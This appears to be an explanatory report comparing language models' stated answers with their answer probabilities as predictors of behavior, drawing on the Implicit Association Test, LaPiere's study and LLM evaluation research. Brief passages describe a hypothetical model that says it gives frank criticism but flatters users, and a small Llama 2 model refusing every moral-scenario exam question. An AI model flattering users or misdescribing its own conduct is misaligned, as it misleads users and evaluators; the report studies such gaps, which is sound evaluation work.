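# Do Stated Answers or Answer Probabilities Better Predict What a Language Model Does?

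## The two measures and the human debate they resemble

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do software agents that buy things, write code and give advice with little supervision. The people who build and study these systems want to know which risks, policies and groups of people a given model favors. They usually give the model a questionnaire, and they can measure its answers in two ways. They can read the reply the model writes, or they can look at the probability it assigns to each possible answer before it writes anything.

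A model's stated answer and its answer probabilities can disagree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigned the highest probability to option C on a multiple-choice question but wrote a reply that chose A. Suppose a user later asks the same model for advice on a practical decision about the same subject. If the advice amounts to option A, the stated answer predicted it correctly. If it amounts to C, the answer probabilities did, and if it amounts to B, neither did. The question in this report is which measure predicts what a model does correctly more often.

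Disagreement of this kind was common in the models that Wang and colleagues tested. On questions from opinion surveys, the most probable option and the written choice differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13% for the largest. Those models are old and small by present standards, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism behind the disagreement still applies.

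### From scores to a written reply

A model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the probability of token *i* is

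$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The symbol $\tau$ stands for the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and does the whole computation again for the next token. This drawing is called sampling. The alternative is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the token with the highest logit, so that the same prompt yields the same text.

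The economists Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models questions like whether to choose portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, or portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. The models were told to reply with only A or B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit for "A" is 2, the logit for "B" is 1, and every other token's logit is too low to matter. The model then answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. A remains the more likely answer at all three temperatures. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change these percentages, because only the differences between logits matter.

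If we add the token "Sure" with a logit of 3, then at a temperature of 1 the reply will begin with "Sure" 67% of the time, with "A" 24% and with "B" 9%. An evaluator who compares only the two letters still records a preference for A, by 73% to 27%. But when the reply begins with "Sure", the letter comes several tokens later, from new logits that depend on everything written in between, and it may well be B.

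Training makes such openings likely. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe two phases. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adapt the base model using a smaller set of human-annotated examples or human feedback on its outputs. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. A tuned model answers as an assistant would, so it may begin with a conversational preamble or refuse if the subject is sensitive. Wang and colleagues found that refusals accounted for a good part, but far from all, of the mismatch on opinion questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) concludes that the first token's probability is a less suitable measure for tuned models, even when the prompt tells them to begin with the letter of their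 choice. Nearly every model the public uses has been tuned this way.

### Answers and actions

In this report, a stated answer is the answer a model expresses in text it generates, whether or not it reasons first. When the question is about the model's own values, traits or usual behavior, the stated answer is a self-report. An answer probability is the probability, computed from logits, that a model assigns to an answer option or a whole candidate response. For a single letter, it is one value from the softmax. For a longer response, it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These are two readouts, or ways of taking an answer from the same model, and an evaluator can apply both to the same forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options.

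Anyone can inspect the logits of an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, but companies with closed models often reveal little or nothing about answer probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini exposed no token probabilities at that time and that ChatGPT exposed them for at most the five most likely tokens. Researchers can instead estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Buchanan and Foster do this for the closed models in their study and infer the models' preferences from the counts. Because these estimates are built from stated answers, the two measures are less distinct in such cases than their names suggest.

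A downstream action is something the model does in a separate task, such as giving advice, refusing a request, choosing an option or using a tool. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) look at donation advice, refusals and task performance. The task must be separate because if a second questionnaire item counted as an action, almost any consistent pattern of answers would appear to predict behavior.

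The main reason for not simply observing what a model does is cost. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures both stated preferences and behavior. For stated preferences, the researchers asked a model to rate an activity from 0 to 100, which took a single number in reply. For behavior, they let models work on a task that led to a donation and counted, for each possible recipient, how often each model tried to send the money. They stopped every run at 300 turns to limit the expense, and 106 of the 850 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that limit. Another reason is that developers would like to know what a model tends to do before they release it, and some of the conduct that matters most is conduct nobody wants to provoke for real. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls it critical for safe deployment to anticipate a model's tendencies from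 cheap questionnaire-style probes, though such probes are useful only if they predict what the model does.

### LaPiere's hotels

Social scientists ran into the same difficulty with people. In a study published in 1934, the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere described traveling across the United States for two years with a Chinese couple, when hostility to Chinese people was widespread and written into immigration law. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the establishments and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

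Many later readers took LaPiere's finding as proof that attitudes do not guide behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this misreads LaPiere, who understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way and reported a discrepancy between that tendency and whatever a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's verdict that attitudes obtained by asking are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation." The proprietor answering the letter was considering a category of people, whereas the clerk at the desk was dealing with two particular travelers.

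If attitudes have little to do with conduct, even a good questionnaire won't predict conduct, but if the problem is the questionnaire, a better instrument might. Many psychologists looked for one. They worried that explicit measures, which ask people directly about their attitudes, fail because people may be unwilling to tell the truth, particularly about prejudice, or may not know it. An implicit measure tries to avoid both problems by inferring the attitude from performance on a task that does not ask about it. Response time was the natural thing to record because experimenters had used it since the nineteenth century to study mental operations that people cannot describe.

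### How the Implicit Association Test works

The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, became the most prominent of these instruments. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduce it with a thought experiment. You see alternating faces and names, and must say "hello" to anything male and "goodbye" to anything female, which is easy. Then the rule for names reverses, so you say "hello" to male faces and female names. Each rule is still simple on its own, but following both is slow and error-prone because the combination conflicts with associations you already have. The extra difficulty measures how strong those associations are.

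To measure an attitude, the test replaces one of the two sorting tasks with pleasant and unpleasant words. In their first experiment Greenwald and colleagues paired these words with flowers and insects, expecting faster sorting when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. The same design works for races, age groups or politicians. The standard version for the American presidential election of 2000 ran as follows:

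| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant words | unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | pleasant words, Bush | unpleasant words, Gore |
| 4 | 40 | pleasant words, Bush | unpleasant words, Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | pleasant words, Gore | unpleasant words, Bush |
| 7 | 40 | pleasant words, Gore | unpleasant words, Bush |

Half of the participants start with the Gore pairing, because people tend to respond faster to whichever pairing comes first. During the test, participants are never asked which candidate they like.

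The score comes from the four blocks with combined categories. The method now in general use is the D score, which Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, worked out from tests that visitors had taken on a Yale website. The scorer throws out any response slower than ten seconds, and leaves out any person who answered faster than 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials. Wrong answers carry a time penalty. In one version the scorer replaces the time of each error with the average correct time for that block plus 600 milliseconds. Then, with $M$ for the average time in a block and $S$ for the standard deviation of all times in a pair of blocks,

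$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_6 - M_3}{S_{3,6}} + \frac{M_7 - M_4}{S_{4,7}}\right)$$

A participant might average 700 milliseconds in block 3 and 850 in block 6, then 660 in block 4 and 780 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 300 for each pair. Dividing each pair's difference by its standard deviation gives 0.5 and 0.4, and D is their mean, 0.45. The participant sorts faster when Bush shares a key with pleasant words, which counts on this test as an association in Bush's favor.

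The raw difference is divided by each person's own standard deviation because slow responders produce larger raw differences regardless of their associations. An older person could therefore look more biased than a younger one merely by being slower. Under the earlier scoring rules, the size of a person's IAT effect had an average correlation of between .16 and .30 with that person's general slowness. For the six versions of D that the researchers compared, that correlation stayed within .05 of zero. But according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, people respond with extra caution on the pairings that go against their associations, and this still inflates the D score.

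One of the main criteria for choosing D was that it agreed better with what people said about themselves. That may seem odd, since the measure is meant to detect what self-reports miss. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji defend the criterion by analogy with height and weight. Measuring height more precisely raises its correlation with weight, because height is part of what determines weight. But they also note that adding word problems to a mathematics test would raise its correlation with a verbal test while making it a worse test of mathematics. Similarly, closer agreement between a language model's answer probabilities and its stated answers does not by itself mean that either has become better at predicting what the model does.

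Even with the new scoring, the correlation between the IAT and self-report varied widely by topic. It was about .78 for attitudes to the two candidates and about .17 for attitudes to young and old people.

### Three disputes and a caution

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no linear relation and 1 means one quantity can be calculated exactly from the other. Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, so two quantities with a correlation of .30, which is respectable in much of psychology, share 9% of their variation.

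Reliability is how far a measure agrees with itself across repetitions, wordings and items. Predictive validity is how strongly it correlates with behavior observed separately. A measure can be very reliable and have almost no predictive validity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire thirty times. Each of its five scales had an internal consistency of at least .93 out of a possible 1, but the scores had an average correlation of .09 with human ratings of how the same models wrote. High accuracy within a questionnaire can mislead in the same way. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), preference rankings fitted to some of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes predicted its remaining choices 94% of the time. Those remaining choices were more questions of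 the same kind, so the result is evidence of consistency but doesn't show whether the rankings predict behavior.

Psychologists have argued about whether the IAT gives the same person the same score twice, and whether it predicts what people do any better than asking them. They have also argued about what a gap between implicit and explicit measures means. On a dual-process account, automatic and deliberate processes produce different responses and can involve different attitudes. Critics of that view think there is a single attitude, which both instruments measure imperfectly and in different ways. All of these disputes also apply to language models, and the evidence on models can be grouped by the same questions.

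Several researchers have borrowed concepts and methods from the human debate as well as its disputes. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, survey work that uses the similarity or probability of words in place of reaction time, and they describe models that reject the idea that men are better leaders but then favor male candidates for a leadership post. Buchanan and Foster liken a choice made in a single token to "System 1," the fast, associative mode of thought in dual-process theory. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, count the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers, instead of using logits. This count is arguably more like response time, since it at least measures how much work an answer took.

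Logits differ from reaction times, so the comparison is best treated as a source of questions to test on models. The IAT avoids asking people for their attitude, whereas an answer probability usually comes from the same question that yields the stated answer. This makes the probability a second readout of an explicit measure rather than an implicit measure. The stated answer is sampled from the model's token probabilities, so some agreement between the two is built in, while people's questionnaire replies are not derived from their key-press times. Training a model to stop giving objectionable answers also changes the parameters that produce its logits, so a bias that has disappeared from the text may have disappeared from the probabilities too.

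## When answer probabilities and sampled answers must agree, and why they come apart

Stated answers and answer probabilities must agree when the answer is a single token, the prompt is fixed, the temperature is 1 and the program samples from the whole vocabulary. Each run is then an independent draw from the same softmax that supplies the answer probabilities. If the model assigns "A" a probability of 0.5, the share of runs that answer A converges on 50% as the number of runs grows. Counting enough answers therefore gives the same numbers as calculating the probabilities from the logits, and neither measure can predict a later action better than the other.

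Reading the logits takes much less computation than sampling, because one pass through the model gives all the answer probabilities. A share $p$ estimated from $n$ sampled runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for $p = 0.5$ is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 1 point after 2,500. Sampling is especially inefficient for rare answers, since an answer with a probability of 1% needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

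Thelwall and Yang, in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested this agreement by having OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars, five times each, and recording the probability of each rating as the model gave it. These probabilities were close to the distribution of ratings the same article received in other runs, but did not match it exactly. One likely reason is that the probabilities varied between runs. For one article, four runs produced the same reply, but the probability of three stars was 82% in two of them and 92% in the other two, so a fixed prompt does not guarantee fixed logits on a company's servers.

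### Why a logit difference is a log-odds

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces the softmax to three independent origins: the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959, the economist Daniel McFadden's work of 1974, and the Boltzmann distribution in physics. McFadden's version, the conditional logit model, is the one that connects logits to preferences.

It begins with a person choosing among several options. The utility of option $i$ has a systematic part $u_i$ and a random part:

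$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

The person takes the option with the highest total. The random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose the random part of option $i$ has the value $\varepsilon$. Option $i$ wins if the random part of every other option $j$ is below $\varepsilon + (u_i-u_j)/\tau$. Multiplying the probabilities of those events by the Gumbel density at $\varepsilon$, and integrating over all values of $\varepsilon$, gives

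$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon}S_i\right)d\varepsilon, \qquad S_i = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

The sum includes $i$ itself, which contributes 1. Substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-tS_i}dt = 1/S_i$, and $1/S_i$ is the softmax formula. Dividing $P(i)$ by $P(j)$ then removes everything except the two options:

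$$\ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{u_i-u_j}{\tau}$$

At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a model has to choose which project a city should fund: parks (A), bus lanes (B) or homes for older people (C). With invented logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, and no other tokens possible, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The logits for A and B differ by 0.51, so the odds of A over B are $e^{0.51}$, or about 1.67, which is five to three.

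Buchanan and Foster apply this result to language models and note that anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model, whereas an economist who studies people sees only their choices and has to infer the utilities. The equivalence is a property of the formula, so it does not establish that the logits behave like stable preferences when the wording or order of the options changes. Buchanan and Foster treat that as a question for experiments.

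### When the reply opens with other words

Now suppose the model writes freely and opens with "Sure" 90% of the time, A 5%, B 3% and C 2%. After "Sure", it chooses A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. It can choose C either immediately or after "Sure", so the total probability of C is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 47%. The same calculation gives 23% for A and 30% for B.

An evaluator who compares the letters at the first token finds A in the lead with 50%, but one who reads the replies finds C in the lead with 47%. The sampled answers still converge on the model's probabilities for complete replies. The first-token comparison measures which letter the model would choose in the rare cases when it starts with a letter.

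The 50% for A comes from renormalizing, which means dividing A's 5% by the letters' combined 10%. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for base models, treats the raw probability of the correct option and its probability relative to the other options as separate measures. The two can behave very differently when the options make up little of the total probability. If A falls from 5% to 2% and "Sure" rises to 93%, B becomes the most likely letter, at 43% after renormalizing. The finished replies hardly change, and C is still the most common answer, at 48.5%.

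Thelwall and Yang print a real example of this. GPT-4o mini wrote "Score: 3" and a star. At the first token, "Score" had a probability of 77% and "3" had 0.06%, and no other rating was among the five tokens the researchers could see. Renormalizing over the visible ratings there would have given three stars 100%. Thelwall and Yang instead looked at the fourth token, where the rating appeared, and found 99.7% for three stars and 0.3% for two.

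One remedy is to move more probability onto the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* by listing the options in the prompt and adding as little as one worked example. Accuracy did not always improve, and for some models it fell.

### Answers of different lengths

Instead of using answer letters, evaluators can compare the options by the probability of their full text, or by its logarithm, the log-probability. Each additional token can only lower this score, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that the shortest option will often score highest just because it is short.

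Several corrections are in use. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, lists division of the log-probability by the number of tokens or by the number of characters. A further method compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". The ratio of the two shows how much the question raised the option's probability, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. With invented probabilities for the city's three projects, the rules give these results:

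| Option | Token probabilities | Full text | Average log-probability per token | Full text without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | 0.20 | 0.200 | −1.61 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Bus lanes | 0.40 × 0.35 | 0.140 | −0.98 | 0.007 | 20 |
| Homes for older people | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.108 | −0.56 | 0.009 | 12 |

For the same model, parks rank first by the probability of the full text, homes by the average per token, and bus lanes by the ratio. Only the full-text probability matches how often the model would give each answer when sampled, with "Parks" opening 20% of the replies. The average per token is not the probability of any event, so no amount of sampling would reproduce its ranking.

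Even the full-text probability of an answer leaves out the same answer worded differently. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they can mean the same thing. If the model in the example also writes "Bus-only lanes" in 12% of runs, bus lanes total 26%, more than parks. Anyone reading the replies would count both phrases as one answer. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for the competition with a version of the ratio in the table, which consistently raised the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on multiple-choice tests. Those tests measure whether a model picks the correct answer, so the gain is not evidence that the corrected score better matches what a model would write or do.

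### The top answer and the whole distribution

In the earlier case, the letters hold all the probability, at 50%, 30% and 20%. Greedy decoding always answers A, but a single sampled answer is A half the time, and two sampled answers match each other 38% of the time. A study could therefore report a 50% mismatch between the probabilities and the text even though both came from the same distribution. Comparing top answers with each other, or whole distributions with each other, avoids this problem.

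The top answer also doesn't show how close the other answers were in probability. A model that assigned 98%, 1% and 1% would produce the same greedy answer as this one. In Thelwall and Yang's study, average ratings weighted by probability correlated better with expert judgments of university departments than the single most probable rating did, so the less likely ratings carried useful information.

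In other settings, the choice makes little difference. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five options. On a sample of 100 fables at a temperature of 1, they scored both the letter each model generated and the letter with the highest probability. GPT-4o got 83.0% right with generated letters and 81.5% with the most probable ones, and Llama 3.3 70B got 70.0% and 71.0%. Those gaps are too small to favor either method. The similar scores suggest that reading the first token can work when a model reliably begins with its answer, though they don't prove that the two methods agreed on each fable.

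### Reasoning before the answer

Suppose next that the model reasons about the city's budget before choosing. In 60% of runs it reasons mostly about cost and then gives B a probability of 97%. In the other 40% it reasons mostly about need and gives C a probability of 97%. If the other two options split the remaining 3% equally in each run, the model chooses B in 59% of its replies, C in 40% and A in less than 2%.

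The general formula is

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over every passage of reasoning that the model might write. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, because there are far too many possible passages. The letter probabilities at the end of a single run don't help much either. They show 97% for B or 97% for C, depending on how the reasoning went, and never the 59% and 40% that describe the model as a whole. The letter probabilities from before the reasoning began still favor A. To learn what such a model tends to answer, an evaluator has to run it many times and count, and at that point reading the logits no longer saves anything.

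### First-token mismatch in the models of 2023 and 2024

Wang and colleagues measured how often the first token indicates a different option from the written reply. They asked six models 414 survey questions about public issues, presenting each question's options in ten random orders. They used greedy decoding, so their mismatch rates contain no sampling noise. To identify the option chosen in each written reply, they used a classifier trained on human-labeled replies, which was 99% accurate on test replies.

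Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them an example of the format mostly made it worse. For the largest Llama 2 model, an example ending with "Answer: C" pulled the first token toward C regardless of the question. Its first-token probabilities favored C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the plain instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

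Opinion questions have no correct answer, so we can't tell from a mismatch which readout is wrong. The researchers therefore turned to MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions that do have correct answers. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, added Google's Gemma 7B.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
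| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The written answers were more accurate in every model, but the accuracy gap was large only where the mismatch was large. Gemma 7B's first-token answers did little better than guessing, which would score 25%, while its written answers were right half the time.

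Part of the problem was that the first token often wasn't the answer. Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading the second or third token instead. The choices they read from these later tokens were slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the written answers.

Refusals complicate the comparison. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero there, while the first-token method still extracted a choice each time. The first token was the better measure of what the model knew on those questions, but it was useless for predicting whether a user would get an answer.

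### How firmly newer models commit to an opening

Newer models still strongly prefer certain opening words. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured this preference on math word problems, where the first token is typically "First", "Let" or "To". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely opening token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely had about 0.001%. The top token's probability was 97.4% in the more recent Qwen3.6-27B and 99.5% in the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B.

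The base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability more widely, which suggests that post-training caused the concentration, though the comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible. In other models, Kim and No found that the top token's share of probability rose during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for correct solutions.

The probability of an opening token was a poor predictor of the solution that followed. When Kim and No forced the tuned Gemma 4 31B to start with its twentieth most likely token, it solved 96.6% of the problems, the same as with its most likely one. Different openings can all lead to a math problem's one right answer. The opening might matter more for questions about preferences, which have no right answer, but their test did not include such questions.

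An evaluator who looked for option letters at the start of such a reply would be renormalizing over at most 0.5% of the probability. Yet in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, the same tuned Gemma 4 31B put more than 99.9% on the letters A and B. The prompt there asked for a letter only, and the researchers had started the reply with "I choose Option", so a letter was the natural next token. This usually works well, but Llama 3.1 70B still put 24% of its probability on tokens other than the two letters.

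When the evaluator supplies the beginning of the reply, they measure the probability of A given that the reply starts with those words. This matches how often the model answers A when it replies freely only if the model would have started that way itself, or if the opening doesn't affect the choice.

### Asking the model to write out its probabilities

Researchers can also get a distribution by asking the model to write a probability for each option, such as "A: 50%, B: 30%, C: 20%". This is called a verbalized distribution. It is a stated answer because the model generates the numbers as text, and the mathematics of sampling does not guarantee that they match the softmax probabilities.

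In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to get survey answers from a model, including this one. They gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real respondents to American and German political surveys and asked them to predict each person's answers, producing 32 million simulated responses. Three methods used token probabilities: those of the plain first token, the first token with the vocabulary restricted to the options, and the token after the fixed opening "My answer is". Another three made the model write in a set format: a single choice, some reasoning and then a choice, or a verbalized distribution. In the last two, the model replied freely and then classified its own reply.

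Predictions of individual answers were best overall when the model wrote a choice in a set format. The researchers scored predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed answers against false ones. Compared with first-token probabilities, a single written choice raised F1 by 0.15 to 0.24 on the three questions about voting and made no clear difference on a survey about social change. The fixed opening raised F1 by at most 0.07. Verbalized distributions were best overall at matching the spread of answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Reasoning did not consistently help.

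These results are evidence against using token probabilities to simulate people. They don't show which readout best predicts a model's own behavior, because the readouts were compared with human respondents' survey answers. A model's token probabilities could describe its own tendencies perfectly and still predict German voters' answers poorly. Ahnert and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to studies of a model's alignment.

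Verbalized probabilities can be very poor predictors of a model's own answers. Thelwall and Yang also asked GPT-4o mini to write a percentage for each of the four ratings. More than half of the replies gave 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. For the articles that received those figures, over 90% of the model's ratings were three stars. Nearly every reply gave one star a 10% chance, but the model never awarded it. The percentages looked like a default pattern that had little to do with the article. This result comes from one older model rating journal articles, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but evaluators who want to use verbalized probabilities should first compare them with repeated answers from the same model.

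### Which commercial models disclose token probabilities

Access to the token probabilities of closed models varies by company and even by setting.

OpenAI returns probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position of a GPT-4o reply, as Marcuzzo and colleagues reported in 2025. According to a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, OpenAI has not offered token probabilities for any of its reasoning models since o1-preview. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in January 2026 a developer reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that doing so made probabilities available unless the request also imposed a fixed output format. By the end of March, a contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* was describing the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the expected result for the whole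 GPT-5 series.

Google has expanded access to token probabilities over time. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* (2025), Jiri_Podivin described a failed request for them through Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the interface did not support them. In their June 2026 study, Buchanan and Foster got first-token probabilities from Google for some tests. They used sampled answers for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and Marcuzzo and colleagues had found no access to probabilities for Claude 3.5 either.

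Forum posts are weak evidence, and none of these accounts covers the models released in autumn 2026. The safest assumption for late 2026 is that a closed model returns no token probabilities while it reasons, unless a trial request shows otherwise. Any test of which measure predicts behavior better therefore has to use open-weight models or the few closed ones that still return token probabilities.

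## Asking about a behavior and measuring it in the situation

Studies that compare stated answers with answer probabilities often change the question too. To get a stated answer, they ask the model about itself. To get probabilities, they describe a situation and measure how likely the model is to respond in one way rather than another. If the results differ, the cause could be the change in question or the change in measure.

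Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives honest criticism. There are two things to ask and two ways to read the result:

| What the evaluator presents | Reading the generated text | Reading the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the model itself | "Do you tell people when their plans are weak? Answer Yes or No." Record the word the model writes. | "Do you tell people when their plans are weak? Answer Yes or No." Compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". |
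| The situation in which it would act | "Here is my plan for a café. What do you think?" Judge whether the reply is frank. | "Here is my plan for a café. What do you think?" Compare the probabilities of a frank reply and a flattering one, both prepared in advance. |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 95%, but after the café plan it gives the flattering reply nine times the probability of the frank one. Users later find that it flatters them. The probabilities of the two replies predicted this better than the written "Yes" did, but only because the question had changed. The 95% for "Yes" was just as misleading as the written answer, and anyone could have discovered the flattery by reading a few replies to the café plan. An evaluator who compared only the written "Yes" with the probabilities of the two replies would wrongly conclude that probabilities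 predict behavior and stated answers don't.

A fair comparison of stated answers and answer probabilities therefore has to use the same question for both. Many studies instead vary the question and measure the response the same way each time. For example, Contreras compared questionnaire scores with ratings of the same models' writing. Both came from generated text, so the low correlation between them is not evidence for or against using answer probabilities.

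The word "implicit" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for both indirect questions, as in psychology, and token probabilities. A prompt that asks a model to pair the names of social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words is implicit in the first sense, even though the model answers in ordinary text. Thelwall and Yang instead call ChatGPT's token probabilities "implicit" and the percentages it writes "explicit", although both concern the same direct request to rate an article. Evidence that indirect questions reveal hidden biases therefore doesn't show that token probabilities reveal them too.

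### Questions about language

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which researchers often cite in favor of probabilities, compares two probability measurements that differ only in whether the model is asked a question. In one example, a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", and the grammatical next word is "are". An evaluator can check whether a model has learned this by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" straight after those words. The evaluator can also quote the words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words after the question. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic prompt because it asks for a judgment about language. A model that answered such questions perfectly would produce the same probabilities with both methods.

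They tried both methods on three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (such as whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Each task had three metalinguistic versions.

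The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Their correlation with the results from metalinguistic prompts weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Among the metalinguistic prompts, models that did better than chance were more accurate when they saw both sentences than when they judged one alone.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model can fail a metalinguistic prompt and still have the linguistic knowledge the prompt tests. They scored the metalinguistic answers by their probabilities too, so their results don't show that probabilities are better than generated text. The direct method also had an advantage, because these models were trained to predict the next word. The results do show that a model's answer to a question about its own predictions can differ from those predictions.

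In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) separately tested the effects of changing the readout and changing the question. They borrowed the idea of a task demand from developmental psychology, where it means a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a child may know the answer but not understand the question.

The researchers varied how they measured answers by giving models the same reasoning problem and either letting them write a solution or comparing the probabilities of listed solutions. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. A model passed the probability test if it gave the correct price a higher average log-probability per token than the tempting one, even if it would have written something else.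 The researchers also varied the question by comparing direct probabilities with metalinguistic prompts, as Hu and Levy had done.

The more demanding version lowered scores in both comparisons, and the gap was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. This is a reason to expect smaller gaps in current models than in those of 2023. But the advantage of listed answers depends on which wrong answers are listed. Hu and Frank note that when other researchers chose wrong answers specifically to tempt the model, models did better writing their own answers. The gap also may not shrink in the same way on questions such as whether a model values tradition, because, unlike these tasks, such questions have no correct answer that a more capable model is more likely to find.

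### Values and traits in eight models

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies values and personality rather than language. Its main comparison changes the question and the readout at the same time, but an appendix contains the figures needed to separate their effects.

They gave eight open-weight models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, long and short versions of two questionnaires designed for people. The Portrait Values Questionnaire covers ten basic values, including benevolence, power and hedonism. It describes a person and asks how much that person is like the respondent. The Big Five Inventory covers five broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its items complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who". The models answered by writing a phrase from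 a scale, such as "Somewhat like me", and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the scale.

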